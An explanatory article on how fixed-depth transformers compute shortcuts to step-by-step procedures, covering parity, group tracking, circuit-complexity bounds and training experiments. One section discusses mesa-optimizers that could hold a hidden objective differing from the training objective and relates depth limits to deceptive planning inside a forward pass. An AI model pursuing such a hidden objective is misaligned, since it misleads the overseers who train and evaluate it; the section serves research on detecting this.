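# Parallel shortcuts in fixed-depth transformers: what they learn in place of step-by-step algorithms

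## Why a fixed number of layers rules out some step-by-step procedures

A parallel shortcut reaches the result of a long step-by-step procedure in far fewer steps. Researchers study such shortcuts mainly in transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and for many tasks (following a list of moves, adding long numbers, tracing a path through a maze) the obvious procedure can have more steps than the stack has layers. Trained transformers often get such tasks right anyway. They cannot be running the obvious procedure, so they must be using another method. The method they use matters in practice because it often fails on inputs unlike the training data. It also bears on whether a network can plan ahead without writing anything down.

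### What happens in one pass through the layers

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the toy tasks that researchers use to study shortcuts, a token is usually a single symbol. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for each position in the input. Each layer updates all of these vectors in two steps, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) described when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*.

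The first part of a layer, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, attention scores every position it can draw on (in a language model, that position itself and all earlier ones), converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in those proportions. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, attention in effect copies from that token. If the weights are equal, it averages over all the available positions. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward block, is a small network that computes an update for each position from that position's vector alone, using the same learned weights at every position. The next layer repeats both parts with its own learned weights.

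A forward pass is one run through every layer, from the input to the next output token. In a network with L layers, a forward pass has L rounds of attention and L rounds of feed-forward updates, whether the input has ten symbols or ten thousand. A longer input adds more vectors, but each layer updates them all at the same time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat the network as a circuit that gets wider but not deeper as the input grows, so information can travel at most L steps before the answer comes out.

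A recurrent network, an older kind of sequence model, reads one symbol at a time and computes its new internal state from the previous state and the current symbol, so an input of T symbols takes T updates in strict order. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence because that order prevents hardware from processing the positions of a training example in parallel. By their count, a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to the length of the input, while an attention layer needs a constant number. Replacing recurrence with attention therefore allows faster training, but it also limits how many sequential steps a model with a fixed number of layers can perform.

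Counting layers gives only a rough measure of sequential work, because each layer performs many arithmetic operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between the input and the next token. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at the maximum input length, it calculates upper bounds ranging from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. Part of every such chain is spent summing long lists of numbers, which leaves fewer operations for step-by-step work. Doubling the input length adds only 8 operations to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest, whereas in a recurrent network the same measure grows in proportion to the input length.

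A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought). After each forward pass, the model appends its new token to the input and runs again, so a result that reached the top layer can re-enter at the bottom as text. The model gets one more pass for every token it writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in an ordinary transformer, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. The limit therefore applies to what the model has to work out between one written token and the next.

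### Parity, step by step and all at once

To compare procedures exactly, it helps to have tasks whose steps anyone can count. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, used semiautomata. A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, and a rule δ that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

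Here σ_t is the t-th symbol and q_t is the state after it. Given a starting state q_0 and T symbols, the task is to report the states q_1 to q_T. A Rubik's cube is a semiautomaton, with the arrangements of the cube as states and the turns as symbols. So is a piece that moves left and right along a short row of squares and stays put when a move would take it past either end. Whether a left move changes the piece's position depends on where the piece already is, so finding its last position seems to require working out all the earlier ones.

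A recurrent network suits this task because its update can simply be δ. A transformer could imitate it by having layer t carry out the t-th update, but that takes at least as many layers as symbols. Liu and colleagues note that in practice inputs can run to thousands of tokens while the depth can be as small as six layers, which is too few for this procedure.

The correct answer may still be within reach, and parity is the simplest case. A coin starts heads up (state 0). The symbol 1 means "flip it" and the symbol 0 means "leave it". Take the string 01101, an example from the slides that Liu and colleagues made for their paper:

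| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State, flipping one symbol at a time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Flipping the coin one symbol at a time takes five updates in a row, because each state depends on the one before it. Counting the 1s gives the final state without computing any earlier ones. The string contains three 1s, and three leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, so the coin shows tails. In symbols, the sequential rule is q_t = q_{t−1} ⊕ σ_t, where ⊕ flips the state if σ_t is 1, and the parallel rule is q_t = (σ_1 + … + σ_t) mod 2.

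A single transformer layer can do the counting version. Attention weights all positions so far equally, which gives the fraction of 1s among them, here three fifths. The network also encodes each token's position, so it can recover the count from the fraction, and the feed-forward block then maps the count to its remainder. This happens at every position at once. A string of a hundred symbols therefore still takes only one layer, though with a larger feed-forward block because there are more possible counts, whereas the sequential rule takes a hundred updates in order.

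Low depth alone is easy to achieve if the network can be arbitrarily large. A network could in principle store the answer to every possible input, but for strings of 100 bits that means about 10^30 entries. It could also split a 10,000-bit input among 100 layers, but each layer would then have to distinguish about 10^30 possible 100-bit chunks. Liu and colleagues therefore define a shortcut by how its depth grows. A shortcut is a family of networks, one for each input length T, that reports every state correctly and whose depth grows more slowly than T. In a useful shortcut, the width also grows no faster than some polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and symbols. They proved that every semiautomaton has such a shortcut, though how shallow it can be depends on the structure of δ.

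Nobody expects a shallow solution for some problems outside the class of semiautomata, which have a fixed, finite number of states. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to illustrate the difference. Extra helpers speed up an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled independently, but they don't help with a hard one, where each blank depends on the others. They argue that simulating colliding particles and making good sequences of decisions are like the hard puzzle, on the standard but unproved assumption that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps cannot be solved much faster in parallel. They also note that their argument is about the general case, and that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that turn up in practice, or come close enough to be useful. A proof that a task is serial therefore doesn't show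 that a transformer will do badly on the examples people give it.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Elsewhere in machine learning, "shortcut" usually has a more negative meaning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly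 on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Counting the 1s in a string saves depth and gives the right answer on every string. The star-and-moon rule, by contrast, relies on a cue that happens to hold in the training data, and it would be wrong however many layers the network used. People arguing about whether transformers "only learn shortcuts" misunderstand each other when one means saved depth and the other means misleading cues.

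A shortcut that saves depth can still fail on new data, as parity shows. The sequential rule has four cases (two states, two symbols), and a typical training string contains each of them many times. The counting rule depends on the number of 1s, which can take 101 values in strings of 100 symbols, but random strings nearly always have a count within about 15 of 50. A network that has learned the right remainder only for the counts it has seen can be wrong on rare ones, which is what Liu and colleagues found when they changed the mix of symbols. This solution is brittle, even though a network that had learned the remainder for every count would always be right.

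### Searching or following rules

The same depth limit applies to planning, which makes it relevant to concerns about the goals of trained systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained model that does this internal search is called a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word chosen as the opposite of "meta", because training is already one optimizer and the model is a second one beneath it.

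The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Good play alone doesn't show whether a chess network compares possible continuations or adds up many pattern rules, each of which raises the score of some moves (a bag of heuristics).

The difference matters because training scores only a model's behavior, so a mesa-optimizer can score perfectly while holding an objective that differs from the one in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be reaching doors or reaching red things, and its behavior in training would not show which. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the red objects. A set of rules has no separate objective that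 could differ in this way, and on unfamiliar inputs it would more likely make errors than competently pursue something else. *searching for searching for search* describes the hope that, if a model does search, researchers could find the search process, read off its goal and perhaps replace it. The essay argues that firm evidence that a model does not search would also be useful, since it would suggest that the model generalizes less well and is less likely to be deceptive.

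NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that a transformer's cap on serial steps rules out any search that needs many of them, even if the search has a short description. Layers also don't share weights, so if a search evaluates positions at several stages, training has to produce a separate copy of the evaluator in each layer that uses one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar expectation from complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass. These limits don't rule out a short search, one or two moves deep. *searching for searching for search* questions whether there is a sharp line between search and heuristics, since a network with few steps has to approximate parts of a long search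 with heuristics. That seems right, so it is more useful to ask how many candidates a network compares and how far ahead it looks.

The biases of the training process also affect which of the possible solutions a network learns. A simplicity prior favours solutions with a short description, and a speed prior favours solutions that need less computation to run. Both terms come from the theory of prediction, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines them precisely. Ray Solomonoff's simplicity prior gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The paper's version of the speed prior, an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, also divides by the running time, so doubling the running time also halves the weight.

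There is fairly direct evidence that neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew random weights for small networks a hundred million times and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven bits each draw computed. Functions whose output tables compress well appeared exponentially more often than the rest, and when the experimenters weakened this bias, trained networks generalized worse on simple targets. However, the compressibility of an output table does not show how many steps it took to compute, so the result does not settle whether networks have a speed prior.

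A general search method for solving mazes has a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze, but it takes more work to run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. A fixed number of layers differs from both penalties because it rules out long serial computations altogether, whereas a penalty on running time would pick the quicker of two solutions that both fit. An ordinary transformer also runs all L of its layers on every input, so a solution that needs only three of them saves no time.

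## What shallow transformers can compute in principle

Parity has a one-layer solution because only the number of flips matters. In most tasks the order of the steps matters too, so a plain count of the symbols is not enough. Liu and colleagues constructed shortcuts for such tasks mainly by combining moves before applying them and by keeping counts that account for order. A game with three cups is small enough to show both methods.

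Three cups, numbered 1, 2 and 3, stand in a row. The move a swaps the cups in the first two places. The move b shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup moving to the front. Doing a twice or b three times returns every cup to its starting place, so a² = b³ = 1, where 1 means leaving the cups alone. If moves are read from left to right, ba = ab⁻¹, because shifting right and then swapping has the same effect as swapping and then shifting left. Starting from 123, both give 132. Doing a and then b gives 321, so the order of the moves matters.

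Here is the word abbabaab, played one move at a time:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | | a | b | b | a | b | a | a | b |
| Cups | 123 | 213 | 321 | 132 | 312 | 231 | 321 | 231 | 123 |

The cups end up where they began. Finding this out took eight updates, and each one needed the arrangement before it.

### Combining the moves before applying them

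Two moves in a row amount to a single reordering, which can be worked out without knowing how the cups stood beforehand. The pair ab always swaps the two outer cups, and ba swaps the last two. A network can therefore split the word into the pairs ab, ba, ba and ab and work out all four at the same time. In a second round it combines neighbouring pairs. Swapping the outer cups and then the last two turns 123 into 321 and then 312, so (ab)(ba) = b. In (ba)(ab) the two swaps in the middle cancel, which leaves b². The third round gives b · b² = b³ = 1, the same answer as before.

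This works because composition is associative, so the moves can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Eight moves take three rounds, and doubling the number of moves adds only one more round.

The simulation task requires the state after every symbol, and a small change to the pairing computes all of those states at once. In the first layer, each position combines its own move with the move one place earlier. In the second layer, it combines that result with the result from two places earlier, and in the third, with the result from four places earlier. Position 8 therefore covers moves 7 to 8, then 5 to 8, then 1 to 8, while position 6 covers moves 5 to 6, then 3 to 6, then 1 to 6. Computer scientists call this an associative scan, or a parallel prefix sum. It suits a transformer well because an attention head can put nearly all its weight on the one earlier position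 it needs, and the feed-forward block can then compose the two moves.

Liu and colleagues used a scan of this kind to prove that transformers can simulate every semiautomaton with depth O(log T), meaning that the number of layers grows no faster than a constant times log T. At one round per layer, 100 symbols take seven layers and a million take 20. The width depends on the number of states, n. A combined move is a list of n destinations, one for each possible starting state, so the vector at each position needs only about n numbers. Composing two such lists takes a feed-forward block with a width of order n².

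The same method covers some systems whose states are not a finite list. In a weighted automaton with n states, the current state is a row of n real numbers, and each symbol σ has an n × n matrix A^σ that multiplies the row. Over a whole string x the automaton computes

f(x) = αᵀ A^{x₁} A^{x₂} … A^{x_T} β

where α holds the starting weights and β turns the last row into a single number. Hidden Markov models, which statisticians use to model sequences with unseen causes, are an example. Matrix multiplication is also associative, so a network can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, proved that O(log T) layers are enough for every weighted automaton. Their exact version needs attention that selects a single position and special layers that multiply two vectors together. With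 standard components the simulation is approximate, but it can be as precise as one likes without making the network any larger. The extra cost is in width, since a combined step is now a matrix of n² numbers.

Rizvi and colleagues also treat automata that work on trees, where the state of each node depends on the states of its two children, as in parsing a sentence. Their proof that logarithmic depth is enough covers only balanced trees, which stay short even with many leaves. The height of a lopsided tree can be almost equal to its number of leaves.

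In all these cases, a long run of steps has a compact summary, either a list of destinations or a matrix. A program with a large memory may not have one. The combined effect of a thousand of its steps may take as long to write down as the steps themselves, in which case pairing saves nothing.

### Keeping counts that allow for order

The cups also have a counting solution, which needs even fewer layers on long words. Because ba = ab⁻¹, every swap can move to the front of the word, reversing the direction of each shift it passes. The word then reduces to some number of swaps followed by some number of shifts. Each b counts as +1 if an even number of swaps comes after it and as −1 if an odd number does.

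In abbabaab, the four shifts are followed by three, three, two and zero swaps, so they count as −1, −1, +1 and +1, which add up to 0. The four swaps cancel because their number is even. The cups therefore end up where they started.

A language model can't attend to later symbols, but it can get the same result from earlier ones. It gives each shift a sign based on the number of swaps before it, adds up the signed shifts, and reverses the sign of the total if the number of swaps so far is odd. One layer can count the swaps up to each position, as in parity. A second layer can average the signed shifts, recover their sum and take the remainder after division by 3. Two layers can therefore handle a word of any length, if the feed-forward blocks are wide enough for the possible counts. Liu and colleagues describe a more general form of this game, in which a walker on a ring of places follows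 the commands "advance" and "reverse", and "reverse" changes the direction of all later advances. With three places, the game has the same structure as the three cups.

We have now split the cups game into two counters. The first counts swaps modulo 2, and the second adds up signed shifts modulo 3 in a way that depends on the first counter's value. The reorderings of the cups form a group, which is a set of reversible operations that includes the combination of any two of its members. A group is solvable if it can be split completely into counters, each of which may depend on the values of the ones before it.

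Many semiautomata also have moves that no later move can undo, such as overwriting a stored value. The simplest example is a flip-flop, a memory with the commands "store 1", "store 2" and "do nothing". Its state is the value stored most recently, so one attention head can find it by attending to the latest command that isn't "do nothing".

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every semiautomaton breaks down into memories of this kind and groups that can't be broken down further, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The pieces form a cascade, where each reads the input and the states of the pieces before it. A semiautomaton is solvable if the only groups in its cascade are counters. One transformer layer can run a counter or a memory, and the cascade's length depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. Liu and colleagues concluded that every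 solvable semiautomaton has a shortcut of constant depth.

The guaranteed construction has depth O(n² log n), and one term in the width of its feed-forward blocks is n raised to a power of order 2^n. For the six arrangements of the cups (n = 6), with the hidden constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, this means about 93 layers and a width of about 10^50. A scan over 100 symbols needs only seven layers. The general constant-depth construction is therefore shallower than a logarithmic-depth scan only on inputs longer than anyone will ever use. The theorem is more useful as a sign of which tasks might have very shallow solutions, since parity and the cups need far less than the bound allows.

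The width also has a term that grows in proportion to T, as does the number of possible counts. Liu and colleagues note that this term disappears if the block has units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, which repeats as remainders do.

### A piece on a row of squares

The gridworld task, in which a piece moves left and right along a row and stays put at the ends, is a useful test of the general theorem. Its moves aren't reversible, since a blocked move and a successful one can lead to the same square, and it is one of the worst cases for the general decomposition. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found a solution with only two layers, however long the row or the sequence of moves.

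The difficulty is that a simple tally of right moves minus left moves goes wrong as soon as a wall blocks the piece. Suppose that the row has four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and the piece starts on square 0:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | R | R | L | R | R | R | L | L |
| Tally | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Square | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

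At the end the tally is 2 but the piece is on square 1, because the right-hand wall blocked the sixth move. The tally holds enough information to correct the mistake. Between steps 3 and 6 it rose by 3, the full length of the row, so wherever the piece stood at step 3, it must have been at the right-hand wall, on square 3, at step 6. The tally has since fallen by 2, so the piece is now two squares to the left, on square 1.

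The general method is to look back until the tally has covered the full length of the row, which identifies the last wall that certainly stopped or held the piece, and then count from there. (At the start of a sequence, we can imagine earlier moves that push the piece against a wall and then walk it to its first square.) The first layer computes the tally at every position, and attention heads in the second layer search for the most recent wall. The two-layer version needs an operation that picks the largest of several numbers. Without it, the feed-forward block has to be either exponentially wide in the number of squares or slightly deeper, by order log n. A two-dimensional grid is two such rows, one for each direction, which the network can handle in parallel.

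The costs of the main constructions are as follows, for n states and T symbols:

| Task | Depth | Size of each position's vector | Attention width | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any semiautomaton | O(log T) | O(n) | O(n) | O(n²) |
| Solvable semiautomaton | O(n² log n) | 2^(O(n log n)) | 2^(O(n log n)) | n^(O(2^n)) + 2^(O(n log n)) · T |
| One-dimensional gridworld | 2 | O(1) | O(n) | O(T) |
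| Weighted automaton, approximately | O(log T) | O(n²) | O(n²) | O(n⁴) |

### Why five cups are harder than four

With four cups there are 24 reorderings, which can still be broken down into counters modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2. With five cups there are 120, which form a group called S5. The first counter can again track the number of swaps modulo 2. That leaves the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps, a group called A5, which can't be broken down further.

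A group can be split into simpler parts only if it contains a smaller normal subgroup. This is a collection of moves, closed under combination, in which making any move of the group, then one from the collection, then undoing the first move always gives a move in the collection. The shifts of three cups form such a subgroup, because making the same swap before and after a shift gives another shift. This property made the signed count possible. A5 has no normal subgroups except the whole group and the move that does nothing, so tracking its moves can't be split into separate counters in this way. A5 has 60 elements and is the smallest group that is not solvable.

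That shows only that one method fails. The case that no other constant-depth method works comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problems matter here, and both allow only as many gates as some polynomial in the length of the input:

- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with depth of order log T, using NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.
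- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth, using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at most, or at least, k of them are 1. An "at most 3" gate outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s.

Threshold gates make counting easy, so parity is in TC0. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute the parity of long strings, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. In 2022 Liu and colleagues described it as a major open question whether NC1 contains anything more, and the usual conjecture is that it does.

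David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof turns a circuit into a string of reorderings, where a cycle that moves all five objects represents "true" and no change represents "false". Suppose one string performs the cycle g if x is true, another performs the cycle h if y is true, and each does nothing otherwise. Running the first string, then the second, then the first in reverse, then the second in reverse changes nothing unless x and y are both true, in which case the result is g h g⁻¹ h⁻¹. If g moves objects around the places 1→2→3→4→5→1 and h moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1, the result moves them 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a cycle through all five places.

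The combined string computes "x and y", and its output has the same form as its inputs. A few fixed moves convert one five-place cycle into another, so the output can feed the next gate. One more fixed move turns "true" into "false" and vice versa. Each level of gates makes the string about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a string of only polynomial length. With three cups, the construction fails at the second level, because combining a swap and a shift in this way gives a shift, but combining two shifts in the same way always leaves the cups where they started.

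If a constant-depth threshold circuit could track five objects through any string, it could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Liu and colleagues showed that, unless this is the case, no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and O(log T)-bit numbers can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton once T is large enough, even if small numerical errors are allowed. Tracking a single ball under one of five cups is already enough to run Barrington's construction, because a cycle through all five places moves every object.

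AI systems settled several other old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but whether TC0 and NC1 differ still seems to be open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's October results on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title indicating a separation of TC0 from NC1. Fortnow also wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the November proof of this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes. The lower bound for transformers therefore still seems to rest on a conjecture, though most people in the field expect it to be true.

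### Limits that apply to every task

The limit on depth applies to much more than semiautomata. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, in which each number has O(log T) bits, can only solve problems in TC0. That many bits are enough to point to any position in the input (11 bits for the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take), but too few to pack a long input into a single vector. The result holds because threshold gates can carry out the arithmetic of one layer, including attention's sums over all positions, in constant depth, so the total depth for a fixed number of layers is also constant.

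The result depends on the assumption about precision. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program relied on numbers with infinitely many digits. Other early results assumed that each attention head selects a single position, which leaves the network unable to tell whether most of its input bits are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption lies between these and is closer to real models. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) later extended the bound to numbers with far more digits than anyone could use in practice, which makes it less likely that the result is only due to rounding.

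Merrill and Sabharwal's version is also "uniform", meaning one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Without that condition, a family of circuits could have the answers to problems that no algorithm can solve built in for each input length, and comparing it with ordinary algorithms would mean little.

Several familiar problems lie outside the bound if standard conjectures hold, including solving systems of linear equations exactly and deciding whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal also list general planning, which can be ruled out without any unproved conjecture. They also built a transformer that takes the description of a TC0 circuit as part of its input and evaluates the circuit correctly, so fixed depth still allows a good deal of general-purpose computation.

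They suggest that the limit comes with the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Any architecture that is as easy to run in parallel is likely to face a similar limit, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also mention, without claiming evidence, that the limit might help learning by leaving fewer solutions to choose from.

We can conclude little about any particular model from these results, for two reasons. They concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a given network may solve every case of practical size. For example, a scan can track five cups through a million moves in 20 rounds. The bound also applies only to a single forward pass, so it no longer holds once a model reads its own output.

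The first condition raises the question of what a network gains if its depth can grow slowly with the input. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) reports that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that about log T layers are sufficient and necessary to recognise regular languages (the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise) and to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Log T layers can't be necessary for every regular language, since the strings with an even number of 1s form one and a single layer can recognise them. For harder languages, such as those based on S5, the necessity claim depends on the same kind of conjecture as Liu and colleagues' lower bound. Still, logarithmic depth removes the distinction between solvable and non-solvable semiautomata, and it requires one more layer each time the input doubles in length.

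### Results that arrive too high in the stack

Mozer and colleagues point out that even when a network has enough layers to find the current state, its early layers can't use the result. When a model updates a state word by word, each update puts the state in a higher layer. A shortcut avoids this by computing the state directly from the whole input. But if the shortcut takes ten layers, its result is available only from layer ten upwards, so the first nine layers at every later word have to work without it.

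Their example is a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked what he should wear there, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank, but when then asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it said he very likely would. Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2, a smaller open model. In its early layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the two meanings, and only in later layers did it represent the river meaning. When the model processed the question about the cash machine, its early layers could not use that later result and could start from the more common association of banks with money.

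This is a weaker kind of limit than the circuit bounds, because a model could work out the meaning again at each new word, or use later layers to correct what earlier ones produced. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are much less prone to this error. But the layers a shortcut uses are no longer available for whatever depends on its result, so a network that must find the state and then reason from it has to do both within its fixed number of layers.

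Running the same layers several times before each output adds depth, but Mozer and colleagues point out that each update still moves the state upwards, so the model eventually runs out of depth. To track an arbitrary state indefinitely, the model needs the result at one word to influence the early layers at the next. Written reasoning allows this, but Mozer and colleagues would prefer a recurrent connection inside the network, even though it would slow training, because people settle the meaning of a word without deliberating.

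### A solution can exist without being learned

All of the constructions above are weight settings that someone could choose by hand. Both Liu and colleagues and Mozer and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't settle whether training would find them.

A decomposition may be hard to find. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees that one exists but gives no efficient way to find it, just as every whole number has prime factors that may be very hard to compute. Some related problems about automata are PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe rules out any efficient general method. Even small systems have many candidates, since n states and k symbols allow n^(nk) possible transition rules, or more than two billion for six states and two symbols.

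Every round of the scan composes moves in the same way, but the transformer has to learn how to do this separately in each layer. It also has to learn to attend one place back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. The training data contains only states, so it doesn't directly show the combined moves that the scan produces as intermediate results.

These worst-case arguments don't show what happens with typical tasks and ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a range of semiautomata and often got very accurate models. They say their theory can't yet explain this success.

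## Whether ordinary training finds the shortcuts

To see whether training reaches such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 semiautomata. Seven were counters with two to eight states (parity is the smallest), and two more ran two or three parity counters side by side. Two were gridworlds, with four and nine squares, and one tracked nested brackets up to four deep. The remaining seven were groups in which the order of the moves matters. They included the reorderings of four and five objects (S4 and S5), the half of each that takes an even number of swaps (A4 and A5), and the three-cups game, represented as the turns and flips of a triangle.

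The networks followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, with 1 to 16 layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position. Every batch contained newly drawn random strings of 100 symbols, labelled with the correct state at every position, and the network had to produce all 100 states for each string in one forward pass. Training used ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and nothing in it favoured one method over another.

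On every task, some networks got more than 99% of the states right on new strings of the same kind. For a selection of the tasks, these are the smallest depths at which the best of 20 runs passed 99%, with the accuracy of the median run at the same depth:

| Task | States | Layers needed by the best run | Median run at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 31 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Gridworld, nine squares | 9 | 2 | 100% |
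| Parity | 2 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Turns and flips of a square | 8 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Three cups | 6 | 5 | 81.3% |
| A5 | 60 | 7 | 77.2% |
| A4 | 12 | 10 | 74.1% |
| S4 | 24 | 13 | 91.0% |
| S5 | 120 | 13 | 91.2% |

The networks can't have memorized the strings. Training used between 600,000 and 5 million of at least 10^30 possible strings, so it would almost never have included a given test string. The networks could still have memorized something smaller, such as whether each count of 1s is odd or even in the parity task, and Liu and colleagues expect some of the remaining errors to come from counts that never appeared in training. Accuracy is averaged over positions, so a network at 99% makes about one mistake per string.

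### Harder groups, deeper networks

The order of difficulty mostly follows the theory. The bracket and gridworld tasks, which contain no groups, were the easiest, and large groups in which order matters needed the most layers. Training needed three layers for the group formed by the turns and flips of a square and six for the quaternion group, although both have eight elements and so the same number of states. The square's group splits into two simpler parts, but the quaternion group doesn't split this way, and the general construction has to embed it in a larger group first.

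Theory and training match only loosely, though. The three-cups game has a two-layer solution if the feed-forward blocks are wide enough, yet the best three-layer run got only 47% of its states right, where guessing would get 17%. A4 is a solvable subgroup of A5, which is not solvable, but A4 needed more layers than A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may have been easier to learn because a label that identifies one of 60 states gives the network more information than a label that identifies one of 12.

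*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) made a fairer comparison, between A5 and a solvable group of the same size that combines A4 with a separate counter modulo 5. At a given depth, transformers did as well or better on the solvable group than on A5. But even the solvable group required more layers as the strings grew longer, although it has a constant-depth solution. A single-layer recurrent network learned both groups at every length. So training does find shallow solutions, but these results give little evidence that it finds the constant-depth ones.

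For A5 itself, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured how much depth a longer string costs. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves, and recorded how far into a sequence the best run stayed at least 95% accurate. With d layers and a reach of n moves, the results fitted

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the length cost about five layers, against four in the construction they had proved possible. On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. At a depth of six, going from 512 to 1,024 numbers per position added only about seven moves.

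By the same formula, a string of 100 moves needs about 16 layers, but Liu and colleagues succeeded with seven. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in the tasks, since Liu and colleagues used only three different moves and Merrill and Sabharwal used all 60 elements of the group. In any case, the number of layers that "A5" needs depends a good deal on the set-up.

Accuracy alone can't establish that the A5 networks learned an associative scan, even though a scan over 100 symbols also takes seven rounds. The same scan would solve S4, where training needed 13 layers, and at this length constant-depth and logarithmic-depth solutions can look alike. Liu and colleagues saw attention patterns in their gridworld models that resembled their own construction, but they don't claim that the networks implement it.

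### The best of 20 runs

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether gradient descent can reach a shortcut at all, so it was reasonable to report the best run, but a typical run could be much worse. On parity, the best 12-layer run got 100% of the states right and the median run got 86%. With three parity counters side by side, the best three-layer run reached 99.9%, but the best 16-layer run reached 81% and the median 16-layer run 48%. The deeper network could represent everything the shallower one could, so its lower accuracy came from training.

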